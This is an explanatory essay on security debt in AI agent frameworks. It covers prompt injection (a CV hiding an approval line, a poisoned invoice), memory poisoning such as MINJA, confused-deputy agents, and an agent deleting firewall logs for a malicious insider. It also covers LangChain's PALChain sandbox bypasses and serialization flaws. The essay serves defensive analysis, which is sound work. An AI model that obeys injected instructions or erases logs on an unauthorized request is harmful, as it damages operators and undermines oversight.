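# Security debt in AI agent frameworks: why protections trail new tools, memory and messaging between agents

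## Agent frameworks and what security debt means

An agent framework is software that connects a large language model to tools, memory and other agents. The model alone only takes in and produces text. The framework carries out the actions that text calls for, such as reading a file, querying a database, sending an email, storing a record for later or passing the job to another agent. LangChain, Langflow and Microsoft Agent Framework are well-known examples. Security debt is known or foreseeable security work that developers leave undone when they ship software, and that somebody must either do later or accept the risk of not doing. Framework developers have often taken on this debt by releasing a new tool connection, memory store or messaging feature before the login checks, isolation, logging and review meant to cover it.

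### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee asks an office assistant to find a supplier's latest invoice, compare it with the order and have the accounts department's agent pay it. The framework handles this request with the loop described in *Running agents*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation. It calls the model, inspects the output, runs any tool calls in the output, switches to another agent if the model hands the work over, and repeats these steps until the model produces a final answer.

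When the request comes in, the system's operator relies on authentication to confirm that the employee is who they claim to be, and on a permission check to confirm that they may ask for a payment. If the framework listens on an open network address with no login, both checks are missing, and the remaining steps run for anyone who finds the address.

The framework now builds a prompt from the developer's instructions, the employee's message, any stored memory and a description of each available tool. A tool is a function the model can ask the framework to run, such as a file read, a database query or a code interpreter. The model's output names one, in this case a search of the invoice folder, with the search terms filled in. The operator is relying on that output to match what the employee wanted. The tool has not run yet, so this is the easiest point at which to stop a mistake. Ordinary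 code can refuse any tool that is not on an approved list, or hold the call until a person approves it. In OpenAI's design, the run pauses for approval and then resumes from the same saved state, so the approval is only as reliable as the protection of that state.

The tool then runs, often with the agent's credentials rather than the employee's. The operator is trusting that the tool's code is safe and that those credentials are not too broad. Narrow permissions limit the damage from a bad call. A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach, matters most where the tool executes code that the model has written. Without one, a flaw can become remote code execution, which means an outsider can run their own code on the host machine. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies in the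 United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes systems that check permissions once, at start-up, and apply a stale "allow" to every later call. The agencies want a policy decision for each action.

When the invoice text comes back, the framework adds this outsider-written text to the prompt for the next round. A developer can label it as untrusted and withdraw risky tools while the model processes it, but the model still receives it in the same stream of text as the employee's request.

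Next, the framework saves a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's working state from which a run can resume or rewind. Agent memory is information an agent stores and reads back in later steps or sessions. In both cases, the operator assumes that nobody has tampered with the stored data and that loading it is harmless. The matching protections are access control on the store, separation between users, and validation on loading.

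Finally, the assistant asks the accounts agent to pay. This is inter-agent messaging, the exchange of tasks, results or instructions between agents. Within one program, the handoff may be little more than a change of instructions and tools. Between two organisations, it is a network message. The receiving organisation needs proof of who sent it and its own rule on whether that sender may order a payment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that both ends authenticate cryptographically and that a human approve high-stakes actions even when several agents agree.

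Each of these steps should leave a log entry. Oversight coverage is the share of an agent's features and actions that logging, approval, isolation, monitoring and review cover, and operators can easily overestimate it. The agencies point out that a tool may run outside the system's monitoring boundary, and that an attacker who misuses an agent with a valid identity leaves log entries that look legitimate.

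### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the model follows as an instruction although the user never gave it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiting system that asks a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. The supplier's invoice could contain a similar line.

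Security engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older flaw in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries fix that flaw by ensuring that the database engine never interprets the input as a command, whatever it contains. A language model has no equivalent separation between instructions and data, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, including both instructions and documents. David C concludes that developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. He also has little faith in filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase. The better course is to limit what an injected instruction can achieve. A simple rule is that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party.

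Developers can clear some security debt completely, for example by adding a login page that they left out of the first release. But no one can currently prevent prompt injection entirely, so the fair test of a framework is whether its permissions, sandbox and approvals still work after the model has followed an injected instruction.

### What each new capability adds

David C argues that once a system calls tools based on a model's output, the possible harm from prompt injection equals the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. So even a perfectly written tool can make the system more dangerous, because it adds actions an attacker could take. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, an agent that installs software patches has broad write access to the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and tidy up the firewall logs, and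 it deletes the logs. The agent's permissions allow the deletion, and nothing checks whether the insider is authorized to request it.

When an agent has long-term memory, an attack can take effect long after it enters the system. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) separates attacks that play out within one session from those that cross sessions. In a cross-session attack, a document that an agent reads during a routine search leaves something in long-term memory that affects unrelated work weeks later. The survey includes an attack called MINJA, in which an outsider who could only send ordinary queries planted entries in an agent's memory with 98.2% success. That figure measures only whether the entries were planted, and the harm depends on what the agent later does with them. A defender who inspects only the later session will struggle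 to find the cause, so a memory feature needs records of where each entry came from, which a stateless chatbot never needed.

Messaging lets one agent draw on other agents' privileges. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent wide access to finance systems and email, and other agents gradually come to rely on what it sends them. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a trusted component that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Standards for these connections multiply the effect because one design choice reaches many products. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking agents to tools, gained authorization only after its first release.

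Chu also argues formally that a control at one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to another. The argument depends on defining the layers with separate trust boundaries, and real controls such as central logging can span several. Still, a login page does nothing about a poisoned memory entry. Research has been slow to follow the newer features. Of 144 classifications that Chu assigned to 116 papers, nine concerned slow-acting attacks on multi-agent coordination, the wider ecosystem of components, or governance. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested cross-session attacks. Chu classified the papers alone, so the exact counts are uncertain, but reclassifying a few papers would not close the gap.

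### From technical debt to security debt

The debt comparison was originally about code quality and did not address security. *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992) described financial software that a small team kept rewriting as it grew. Ward Cunningham compared releasing first-draft code to borrowing. A little debt speeds development if the team soon repays it with a rewrite, and every minute spent on not-quite-right code is interest. In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, he later recalled wanting to explain why the team kept reworking the program to reflect what it had learned.

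Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the software-testing company Veracode, applied the idea to security in early 2011. In Veracode's *A Financial Model for Application Security Debt* (2011), the debt consists of latent vulnerabilities, and the interest depends on factors developers do not control, such as attackers' motivation and the cost of a breach. The model measures debt as expected loss, which is the likelihood of a breach multiplied by its cost. For a financial firm holding 100,000 records, a 15.5% yearly chance of a breach through SQL injection at $248 a record gives an expected loss of $3,844,000. The post describes its own likelihood figure as tenuous because it was calculated by multiplying figures from two separate reports.

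Veracode noted that a software vendor transfers most of its security debt to its customers if it pays nothing when they suffer a breach. Many agent frameworks are free, open-source packages, so the people who decide to ship a feature early are seldom the ones who lose data because of it.

In *Security Debt*, Geer and Wysopal (2013) point out that enemies trigger vulnerabilities, whereas ordinary bugs are triggered by accident. This separates security debt from Cunningham's technical debt, because an attacker can choose to exploit a weakness at the worst moment for its owner. Geer and Wysopal also note that if a supplier ships more than once a week, the results of outside testing always describe an outdated version.

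Since then the term has taken on more than one meaning, one of which is undone or inadequate design work. Martinez, Quintano and colleagues (2021), in *Security Debt*, reviewed 22 publications and concluded that developers incur security debt when they use limited solutions, on purpose or not, to meet a system's security needs. The interest on this debt is accumulating risk, which mostly turns into harm when someone exploits the weakness. Kruke (2022), in *Security Debt in Practice*, also looked for solutions that fall short of a system's security goal.

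In its rival usage, "security debt" refers to old flaws. Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) defines it as known vulnerabilities left unresolved for more than a year, and reports it in 82% of organizations and 49% of applications, up from 74% and 42% a year earlier. Veracode sells security testing, and these figures are its own. Its 2011 definition was very different and included flaws nobody had found yet. *Security Debt in Practice* (Boufaied, Ghaleb and Masood, 2025), which draws on interviews with 22 practitioners, combines the two senses, using the term for both postponed security tasks and unresolved vulnerabilities.

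Under the one-year rule, an agent framework released ten months ago has no security debt, however few protections it has, and a missing login doesn't count until somebody reports it as a vulnerability. The design-work sense covers both cases, so it is more useful for young software. However, it requires somebody to judge what was foreseeable at release, and hindsight makes that judgement too easy.

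### How a flaw becomes a public record

A researcher who finds a flaw normally reports it to the maintainers in private and gives them time to prepare a fix before it is made public. A maintainer or a vulnerability database then publishes a security advisory, a notice of the vulnerability that usually lists the affected versions and the version that contains the fix. A CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a public identifier for one disclosed vulnerability, made up of a year and a serial number. The US non-profit MITRE has long run the system, and it authorises software vendors, GitHub and many other organisations to assign identifiers themselves. The flaw may have entered the code long before the year in its identifier.

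Some advisories never receive a CVE, and some vendors fix flaws without publishing either. A framework with forty CVEs may simply have more researchers looking at it, or a more candid maintainer, than one with four. Prompt injection fits the CVE system poorly because a CVE describes a flaw in a particular product, while the weakness that prompt injection exploits lies in language models generally. Maintainers are more likely to record an injection when it leads to something a patch can block, such as a leaked file.

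CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates severity from 0 to 10. The assessor answers fixed questions about whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack needs a login or a victim's click, and how badly it would damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system. Scores of 9.0 and above are "critical". The same flaw may get different scores from a maintainer and in a database, and the basic score does not account for what a particular installation has connected to the agent.

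CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, started the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog in 2021. It adds a flaw when there is a CVE for it, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. A listing is therefore strong evidence that attackers used the flaw, but a missing entry does little to show that they didn't.

### Protection lag, defaults and adoption

Protection lag is the time between the public release dates of a feature and of the protection meant for it. It cannot show when developers learned of the problem, how long they worked on the fix or whether anyone was harmed in between. A release gate, a condition a feature must meet before it ships, shortens the lag by delaying the feature's release.

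The second date needs care, because a protection can exist but be turned off, or be turned on only in a new version that nobody has installed yet. SQL injection shows how long it can take for an available protection to be widely used. Developers first described the attack in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010. By David C's account, few of the websites built on SQL had dealt with the risk by then. Better defaults came after a decade of breaches. A secure default is a setting that is safe unless the user deliberately loosens it, so it protects people who never read the documentation.

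Agent frameworks leave many of these settings to their users. OpenAI lists input checks, human involvement and tracing among the features of its Python agent toolkit, but the developer's own server handles what OpenAI calls "approval decisions", as well as state storage and tool code. In OpenAI's separate hosted agent service, customers can choose OpenAI's sandbox, their own or none.

The date when users adopt a fix is rarely public. The closest general measure is how long flaws in third-party components stay open in the applications that use them, and Veracode puts the half-life at 358 days. A company that builds its product on someone else's agent framework may take about that long to adopt a fix after the maintainer releases it.

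## How earlier software caught up: Microsoft and internet standards

Decades ago, Microsoft and the engineers who write internet standards released powerful features ahead of their protections, as agent frameworks do now. Both later tried to repair the damage by changing how they approved new work.

### Macros, a memo and a halt

Microsoft Office documents could contain macros, small programs that Word could run as soon as somebody opened the file. In 1995 a virus called Concept became the first to spread widely this way, copying itself from document to document. It did little harm beyond spreading, but a more malicious author could have used the same method to do damage. Later versions of Office warned users about macros, though users could usually still run them with one click.

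The company-wide change came more than six years after Concept. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the security engineer Michael Howard recalled explaining vulnerabilities to Bill Gates, then the company's chairman, in a two-hour meeting in December 2001. On 15 January 2002 Gates sent all employees a memo on "trustworthy computing". IT World Canada reported that he credited added features and a "richly extensible" platform with winning users, but now wanted staff to choose security when new features competed with fixing security problems. Gates also praised a change to Outlook that protected users from email viruses. The Register, in a sceptical introduction to the memo, wrote that this simple change had taken years of public humiliation.

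Within weeks of the memo, by Microsoft's own account, the company ordered more than 11,000 Windows engineers to halt development for 10 weeks of security work. Steve Lipner, a security manager at Microsoft, described a smaller, earlier halt in CODE Magazine's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. He said the team building a core component of .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, had stopped everything except security work in late 2001, just before shipping.

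During the Windows halt, engineers took security training, reviewed code and tested it for weaknesses. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) acknowledges that this work came late, when Windows Server 2003 was already close to finished. Engineers did in a few weeks what they should have done throughout the project. The halt removed a large amount of security debt at once, but Microsoft still needed a way to stop adding more.

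### The Security Development Lifecycle

Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) attached security tasks to each stage of building a product. In *A Decade of SDL*, Lipner dates its launch to July 2004.

A product team began by asking Microsoft's central security team for an adviser, who set the security milestones and the conditions for finishing. At the design stage, the team recorded the software's attack surface, which is every part an outsider could reach. It also built a threat model for each component, listing what the component had to protect, the interfaces that gave access to it, the likely attacks and the planned countermeasures. While writing code, developers followed security standards, reviewed each other's work, ran tools that scan source code for known kinds of error, and tested the program with malformed input. During beta testing they reviewed the code again, including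 code carried over from earlier versions.

The last step before shipping was the Final Security Review, which the central team conducted two to six months before the software was complete. Reviewers interviewed the product team, checked whether it had wrongly dismissed any security bugs, and tested the software against flaws recently reported in similar products. A major release also needed penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. Lipner and Howard did not regard penetration testing as a way to make software secure. If the testers found many flaws, earlier stages had failed, and the team was supposed to return to those stages rather than just fix those flaws and ship.

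No product within the SDL's scope could ship without this review. The reviewers gave the product team and top management a picture of how well the software would withstand attack, rather than a simple pass or fail, so executives seem to have had the power to hold a release. Howard told Naraine (2005), in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, that the directive came from Gates and the chief executive, Steve Ballmer, and covered about 90% of products. The rule applied to software that handled personal or sensitive information, was meant for organisations, or would connect to a network. Games for very young children were exempt.

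### What the bulletin counts can support

Microsoft's early evidence, released in early 2004, was a set of comparisons that counted security bulletins, the notices it published with its fixes. The Windows figures include only bulletins rated critical or important.

| Comparison | Period | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | First 320 days after each release | 40 | 9 |
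| SQL Server 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 15 months each side | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 21 months each side | 7 | 1 |

Lipner presented the SDL paper at a security conference in December 2004. The version he and Howard published the following March compared the two Windows products over the year after release, and Naraine gave its totals as 62 and 24. Those totals are hard to reconcile with the table, because Windows Server 2003 would have needed 15 more serious bulletins in about six weeks. The two counts probably followed different rules. Lipner's claim at the conference was more modest: according to Epstein (2004), in *Review of the 20th Annual Computer Security Applications Conference*, he said products that used the SDL had at least 50% fewer externally reported flaws than products that had not.

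Microsoft had no four-level severity scale when it released Windows 2000, so its staff later rated the old bulletins themselves. In Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004), Howard insisted that they had applied the same rules to both products. Bulletin counts are still a poor measure, because one bulletin can fix several flaws. A timeline in eWeek shows that Microsoft moved to monthly patches in October 2003, six months after Windows Server 2003 came out, which may have changed how it grouped fixes. The SQL Server and Exchange comparisons have another weakness, because each compares a product with itself at an earlier date, and some decline is likely as people find and fix existing flaws.

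Default settings matter too. The Final Security Review significantly affected which features Windows Server 2003 left switched on. The operating system's web server had only one bulletin in two years, for a flaw in a component that Microsoft did not install by default. Safer defaults benefit users, but they don't show that the programmers wrote better code.

Microsoft later made a more clearly flawed comparison, crediting the SDL with a 45% improvement because Windows Vista had 66 vulnerabilities in its first year, while Windows XP had 119 in the same period. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) objected in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* that XP had been on the market for six years by then and had only 28 in its own first year. Comparing first years is unfair to Vista, though, because far more people were probably looking for Windows flaws by 2007. Lipner and Howard called it premature to claim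 conclusively that the SDL worked. The counts make it likely that the SDL helped, but they don't show by how much.

### The macro default, 2022

One of the SDL's principles was "secure by default", which meant turning off features most people did not need. Yet for another 18 years, Office still let users run macros from the internet with a click. A setting to block them existed before 2022, but as the security company Sophos noted in *Office macro security on again off again feature now back on again*, it was off by default and awkward for small businesses and home users to turn on.

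In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block these macros by default. It withdrew the change in early July, citing user feedback, and then set a new start date of 27 July, as Windows Central reported in *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default*. That was almost 27 years after Concept. By then many organisations relied on macros for daily work, so the safe default was much more disruptive than it would have been in 1995.

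Windows labels files that come from the internet, and Office blocks macros in labelled files, whatever the macros do. The warning shown in Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* replaces the old warning's button for running the macro with one for learning more.

### A security section in every standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body behind most of the internet's technical standards, has no workforce it can order to stop work. It publishes documents called RFCs, and companies and programmers decide whether and how to implement them. The IETF does control the text of RFCs, so it requires each one to include a section on security considerations. *RFC3552 Research Methodology* (McFadden and Mills, 2020) dates the requirement to 1998, although the official instructions to authors already contained it in 1997.

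Many authors met the requirement with one sentence, stating that the memo did not discuss security issues.

The IETF also had a more demanding policy. At a meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts, in April 1995, participants agreed that its standards should use the strongest security available, regardless of government limits on exporting encryption. Jeffrey Schiller set out this "Danvers doctrine" in *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols* (RFC 3365, 2002). Under the doctrine, designers must specify strong security and programmers must build it in, but users may leave it switched off. Before 2022, Office users similarly had a protection they could have turned on.

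A year later, in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (RFC 3552), Rescorla and Korver (2003) called earlier security sections "relatively weak" and set out what they should contain. An author must name the attacks that are out of scope and explain why, then say which of the remaining attacks the protocol stops and which it does not. Every author has to consider eavesdropping, replayed messages and tampering, among other attacks. This makes a one-line section much harder to defend, because a reviewer can point to the missing attack.

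The IETF itself supplied boilerplate security wording for documents that define the settings administrators can read or change on network equipment. It includes a warning that changing those settings without proper protection can harm a network. The repeated warning may be accurate, since similar documents share similar risks, but an author can paste it in without analysing anything.

It is unknown whether the rule improved security or just added boilerplate. In 2020, McFadden and Mills were still proposing a way to research the question. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Nir and Westerlund, 2016), an attempt to update the guidance, expired without adoption.

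Steven Bellovin, who had catalogued weaknesses in the internet's core protocols in the 1980s, spoke at the same 2004 conference as Lipner. According to Epstein's notes, he said that the internet's original design had not been meant to be secure and that its users were still suffering the consequences. He wanted engineers to analyse protocols during development rather than afterwards. But he also said that most of the internet's security problems came from buggy code and weak passwords, which no section of an RFC can fix. The security section that the Model Context Protocol now requires in proposals to change it cannot fix them either.

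### New code, old code

Both reforms mainly targeted new work, which makes sense if new work carries most of the risk. Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether it does, partly because they measured different things.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. They traced 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 to the version that introduced each one. They found that 87 of them (62%) were already in the code at the start of that period. Code unchanged since then made up at least 61% of the last version studied, so old code's share of the vulnerabilities was about the same as its share of the code. Finding half of the old vulnerabilities took at least 2.6 years. Reports of them fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

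That decline mattered because Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, had earlier been unable to rule out that people keep finding flaws in a piece of software at a constant rate, in which case patching would hardly improve it. Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking for flaws, so fading interest may explain part of the drop. But Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and also found it becoming less vulnerable. They added that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

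Clark and colleagues studied how soon people find the first flaw in a new software release, using vulnerability reports from 1999 to early 2008 for 700 releases of 38 popular packages. A release had a "honeymoon" if the wait for its first publicly reported exploitable flaw was longer than the wait between the first and the second. Honeymoons occurred in 62% of releases, though they should be rare if people find the easiest flaws first. The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days. The researchers' explanation is that attackers need time to learn an unfamiliar system. This fits their finding that 77% of first flaws also affected earlier versions, whose code attackers had already had time to study.

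Google (2024) reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that flaws are concentrated in new code. It based this on how long flaws survive. If survival times follow an exponential distribution with an average of λ years, the fraction of the original flaws left after t years is e^(−t/λ). *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated an average of about four years from 5,914 CVEs in 11 open-source projects. At that rate, about 29% of the flaws would remain after five years, so new code would have roughly 3.4 times the flaw density of five-year-old code. Google's higher figure, 7.4 times, corresponds to an average of 2.5 years, which is closer to what it has seen in its Android operating system and Chromium browser.

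These ratios come from a formula rather than from counting flaws in old and new files. Survival times are known only for flaws that somebody has found, and the average survival time varied from about two years in Chromium to about seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

Google has stronger evidence from practice. Around 2019 the Android team began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages, which prevent common errors in how programs use memory, while leaving most of the old code in place. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and their number also fell. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported a share below 20% for 2025. Changes written in Rust, one of these languages, also took about 25% less time to review than changes in C++, so this protection did not slow new features down.

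Most of these results are compatible. A line of new code can be more likely to contain a flaw while old code, being more plentiful, still contains most of the flaws. A new release can also look safe for months because few people have studied it. The exception is OpenBSD, where code added or changed after the study began had about 4.7 reported flaws per million lines, compared with 8.6 for the older code, the reverse of Google's pattern. This comparison is rough, since researchers had less time to examine the newer code and renamed files inflated its line count.

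Agent frameworks are young and change quickly, so by Google's account they should have many flaws for their size. Because of the honeymoon effect, a framework's first few months without a CVE are only weak evidence that it is secure.

### What carries over to agents

Much of an agent framework is ordinary code, and the precedent applies to it directly. A missing login or unsafe loading of saved files is the kind of flaw the SDL was meant to catch. Most agents used at work would also fall within its scope, since they handle sensitive information, serve organisations and connect to networks. A threat model can treat each tool, memory store and incoming message as an interface an attacker might reach. The macro case is a strong argument for setting safe defaults before customers depend on unsafe ones.

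Microsoft's organisation is harder to copy. Microsoft could halt the work of 11,000 engineers because it employed them. An agent built on an open-source framework may combine packages from dozens of independent maintainers, which puts its developers in a position closer to the IETF's. A review held months before release, on software that has almost stopped changing, also does not suit a project that ships every week. Smaller reviews of individual features, which Kubernetes and Chromium have, might suit it. An operator can also switch an agent to a different language model without changing the framework's code, so there would be no new code to review.

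The biggest difference is that agents mix instructions and data, as David C described. Office can block a macro and still display the document because a Word file stores macros separately from text. When an agent reads a supplier's invoice, nothing separates instructions from data in this way. Agents also have no equivalent of a memory-safe language, which rules out a whole class of errors before the program runs.

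Developers can still borrow Office's test, which is based on where a file came from, not on what its macros would do. David C's rule of lowering an agent's privileges while it reads an outsider's text works the same way. But unlike a blocked macro, a hidden instruction can still have an effect later. Even if the office assistant loses its payment tool while it reads the invoice, the instruction can distort its summary, and the accounts agent may later act on that summary.

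## LangChain: tools that run model-written code

LangChain is an open-source agent framework whose contributors quickly turned new research papers into working components. One component, PALChain, prompted a language model to write a Python program and then ran it on the host machine.

### What running the code gained

The idea came from a weakness in the language models of 2022, which often set out a word problem correctly but got the arithmetic wrong. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan et al., 2022) had the model write its reasoning as a short program, which a Python interpreter then ran to calculate the answer. For example, if somebody has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, the model writes code that multiplies five by three and subtracts the result from 23, and the interpreter works out how much money is left.

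Gao and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It solved 65.6% of them when it reasoned in prose and 72.0% when it wrote code. On a version with much larger numbers, it solved 23.1% in prose and 61.2% with code. In 16 of the 25 problems they compared across both versions, the prose reasoning hardly changed when the numbers grew, which suggests that arithmetic was the main obstacle.

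The maths problems needed little more than variables and arithmetic, but PALChain also let the model's Python code read files, open network connections and start other programs. This posed little risk in the experiments because researchers had chosen the questions. In a public application, a stranger can use a question to influence the code that the host runs.

### A list that kept growing

PALChain at first ran whatever code the model returned, according to *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, Shen, Dai and colleagues' study of 221 vulnerabilities in 50 agent applications. An attacker could therefore use prompt injection to execute code remotely. GitLab's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023) dates the public record of this flaw to 3 July 2023.

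LangChain's first large step was to move all code with known vulnerabilities to an experimental package. Co-founder Harrison Chase began the transfer on 21 July in a code change titled *remove CVEs* (Chase, 2023). He promised "Zero changes to functionality" and gave users a week to migrate. Ten days later, LangChain (2023) announced the package under the heading "Goodbye CVEs, Hello langchain_experimental". LangChain removed PALChain from the main package in version 0.0.247, according to the vulnerability database Safety.

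Moving PALChain to the experimental package made the main package safer for people who did not need PALChain, because they no longer installed it by accident. People who did need it still ran the same code. Later PALChain flaws counted against the experimental package, so the main package's record looked better than it would have otherwise.

The developers also tried to fix PALChain itself by adding a check that converted each program into a syntax tree, an outline of its operations, and rejected any program that contained forbidden operations. Researchers soon found a way to bypass the check. Safety's *PyPi* (2023) records the bypass as CVE-2023-44467 in an entry created on 9 October 2023.

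The developers lengthened the list, and researchers got past that version too. OSV's *LangChain Experimental vulnerable to arbitrary code execution* (2026) gives this second bypass, CVE-2024-27444, a severity score of 9.8 and lists version 0.0.52 as the fix. In about February 2024, a maintainer reviewing a further extension of the list retitled the change because he did not think LangChain could claim that it fixed the problem. He wrote that any approach based on filtering out bad operations was "impossible to guarantee". LangChain's commit log describes the change more modestly, as one to "enhance protection".

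LangChain set up the experimental package more than six months before this admission, although Shen and colleagues present it as a later decision. Its maintainers were therefore still extending the list long after they had labelled the component as risky.

Safety lists another incomplete fix after February, CVE-2024-38459. On 18 July 2024 the maintainer Eugene Yurtsev blocked "a few more things" and, in the same entry in LangChain's log, called the approach "fundamentally insecure". The developers had made a more useful change earlier that year, *Force users to opt-in into code that relies on the python repl*. Since that change, PALChain does not start unless a developer sets the option `allow_dangerous_code`. This safer default came about a year after the first CVE.

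### Blocklists, allowlists and isolation

PALChain's check was a blocklist, which permits everything except the items on it. An attacker therefore needs only one route to a dangerous operation that the developers missed. Listing every route is especially hard in Python because programs can reach the same function in many ways, and some of what a program will do becomes clear only when it runs. Each fix closed the routes that researchers had reported but gave little indication of how many remained.

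An allowlist permits only the items on it. If its author forgets a harmless operation, programs that need it fail to run, which is inconvenient but safe. For the maths problems that Gao and colleagues used, a list limited to arithmetic, variables and simple loops would probably have kept most of the benefit. The author still has to check that the permitted operations are harmless in combination. Even simple loops can run forever, so PALChain has a default time limit of ten seconds.

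Shen and colleagues object that a strict allowlist could make a product less competitive and conflicts with the purpose of an agent, which is to handle tasks nobody listed in advance. This objection is serious for a general coding assistant but much weaker for a component that does arithmetic. They recommend dividing broad tools into narrower ones, such as giving a data-analysis agent separate tools for fetching data, processing it and drawing charts.

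With isolation, nobody has to decide whether the code is safe. The operator runs it in a sandbox that holds no passwords and cannot reach the company's network, so a malicious program can only damage the sandbox and misuse the data the application gave it. Shen and colleagues describe several practical limits. A service with millions of users may not be able to afford a fresh container, a common kind of sandbox, for every session. Isolation also suits temporary calculations better than jobs that must make lasting changes, such as updating a database. Someone must also decide whether the sandbox may connect to the internet.

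Many developers of agent applications now offer a way to run their software in a container, according to Shen and colleagues. But in the study's sample, developers responded to 93 reported vulnerabilities with filtering rules and to only two with an isolated environment. This is probably largely because filtering rules are quick to write and leave the rest of the program unchanged.

### Whose job is the sandbox?

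LangChain's maintainers shipped components like PALChain because they saw the framework as a way to connect models to outside data and computation, and because users valued how fast new ideas appeared in it. In the 2023 announcement, LangChain said it had been slow to accept some experimental features and hoped the new package would speed this up. Contributors could experiment there without anyone mistaking the results for production code.

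Developers of other projects have made similar arguments. MetaGPT is an agent application that writes software and has to run it to test it. If a user asks for a disk-cleaning program, the program has to delete files, so a filter that blocks deletion breaks the product. Shen and colleagues quote one of MetaGPT's developers on the "tradeoff between security and functionality". A developer of LlamaIndex, a framework that can turn questions into database commands, wrote that such a feature will "ALWAYS" have exploits and that the people who build on it must use it safely.

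This is partly right. The maintainers of a general framework cannot know whether a user wants a particular deletion, and a researcher who types their own questions on a spare machine needs little protection. LangChain added a more technical argument in *Add security notices on PAL and CPAL experimental chains*. A sandbox has to sit outside the Python process that runs the package, and the developers concluded that setting it up "must therefore be the responsibility of the user".

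The premise is sound, because a check that runs in the same process shares its memory and permissions with the code it is supposed to contain. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a framework can start a separate container and send the code there, or refuse to run code until it finds one. PALChain does neither. Once a developer turns on its opt-in setting, the code runs whether or not there is a sandbox.

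"The user" also covers people who differ in what they know and can control. A developer who chooses PALChain sees the warning and can act on it, although the advice in LangChain's source code is to consult "your security team", which someone working alone doesn't have. A company that buys the finished application may not know it contains PALChain. The company's employees and customers, whose data is at risk, cannot configure anything. Shen and colleagues doubt that even those who deploy agents generally know enough to choose safe settings, and they expect many to put convenience first.

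So LangChain's argument works for the first developer but gets weaker with each further step. Only the maintainers' choice of default reaches everyone. LangChain also warns on the experimental package's download page that code without a security notice may still need precautions, so it expects developers to recognise dangers that the maintainers have not pointed out.

LangChain is now winding the package down. Its code repository is archived and last changed on 22 May 2026, according to ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software. When the site checked in mid-June, the package still had about 2.5 million downloads in a month. Automated builds usually account for many downloads, and most of those users may never touch PALChain. But 51 other packages depend on this one, and if a researcher finds a new bypass, there may be nobody to fix it.

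### Saved objects and prompt files

Developers who avoided the experimental package still faced flaws in LangChain's core. The most serious involved serialization, which converts an object in a program's memory into text that can be stored and loaded later. LangChain marks its own objects in that text with an internal label. Its code failed to neutralise the same label in outside data, so LangChain could treat an attacker's data as one of its own objects when loading it.

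GitHub published details of a LangChain flaw, CVE-2025-68664, on 23 December 2025 in *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs*. OSV scores it 9.3. An attacker could obtain secrets from the host's environment variables, where operators often keep passwords and access keys, or create certain LangChain objects that make network calls or access files. An existing restriction limited the attacker to classes in LangChain's own packages.

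The advisory lists 12 kinds of affected use, including message history, caches and older ways of streaming output. Many developers would have used the vulnerable functions without calling them directly. The most common attack route was through extra fields in a model's reply, which prompt injection can influence. An application could therefore be vulnerable even if it loaded only data it had saved itself.

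LangChain fixed the labelling error in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of `langchain-core`. By default, loading now accepts only classes on an allowlist, no longer fetches secrets from the environment, and blocks a template format that can run code. GitHub said most users would not need to change anything.

That is a much better outcome than PALChain's. Saved messages and documents come in a limited number of known forms, so an allowlist can make loading them safer while restricting little legitimate use. PALChain was harder to fix because safety conflicted with open-ended use. The near absence of that conflict here also makes the old defaults harder to justify. LangGraph, the company's framework for longer-running agents, has had related problems with saved state.

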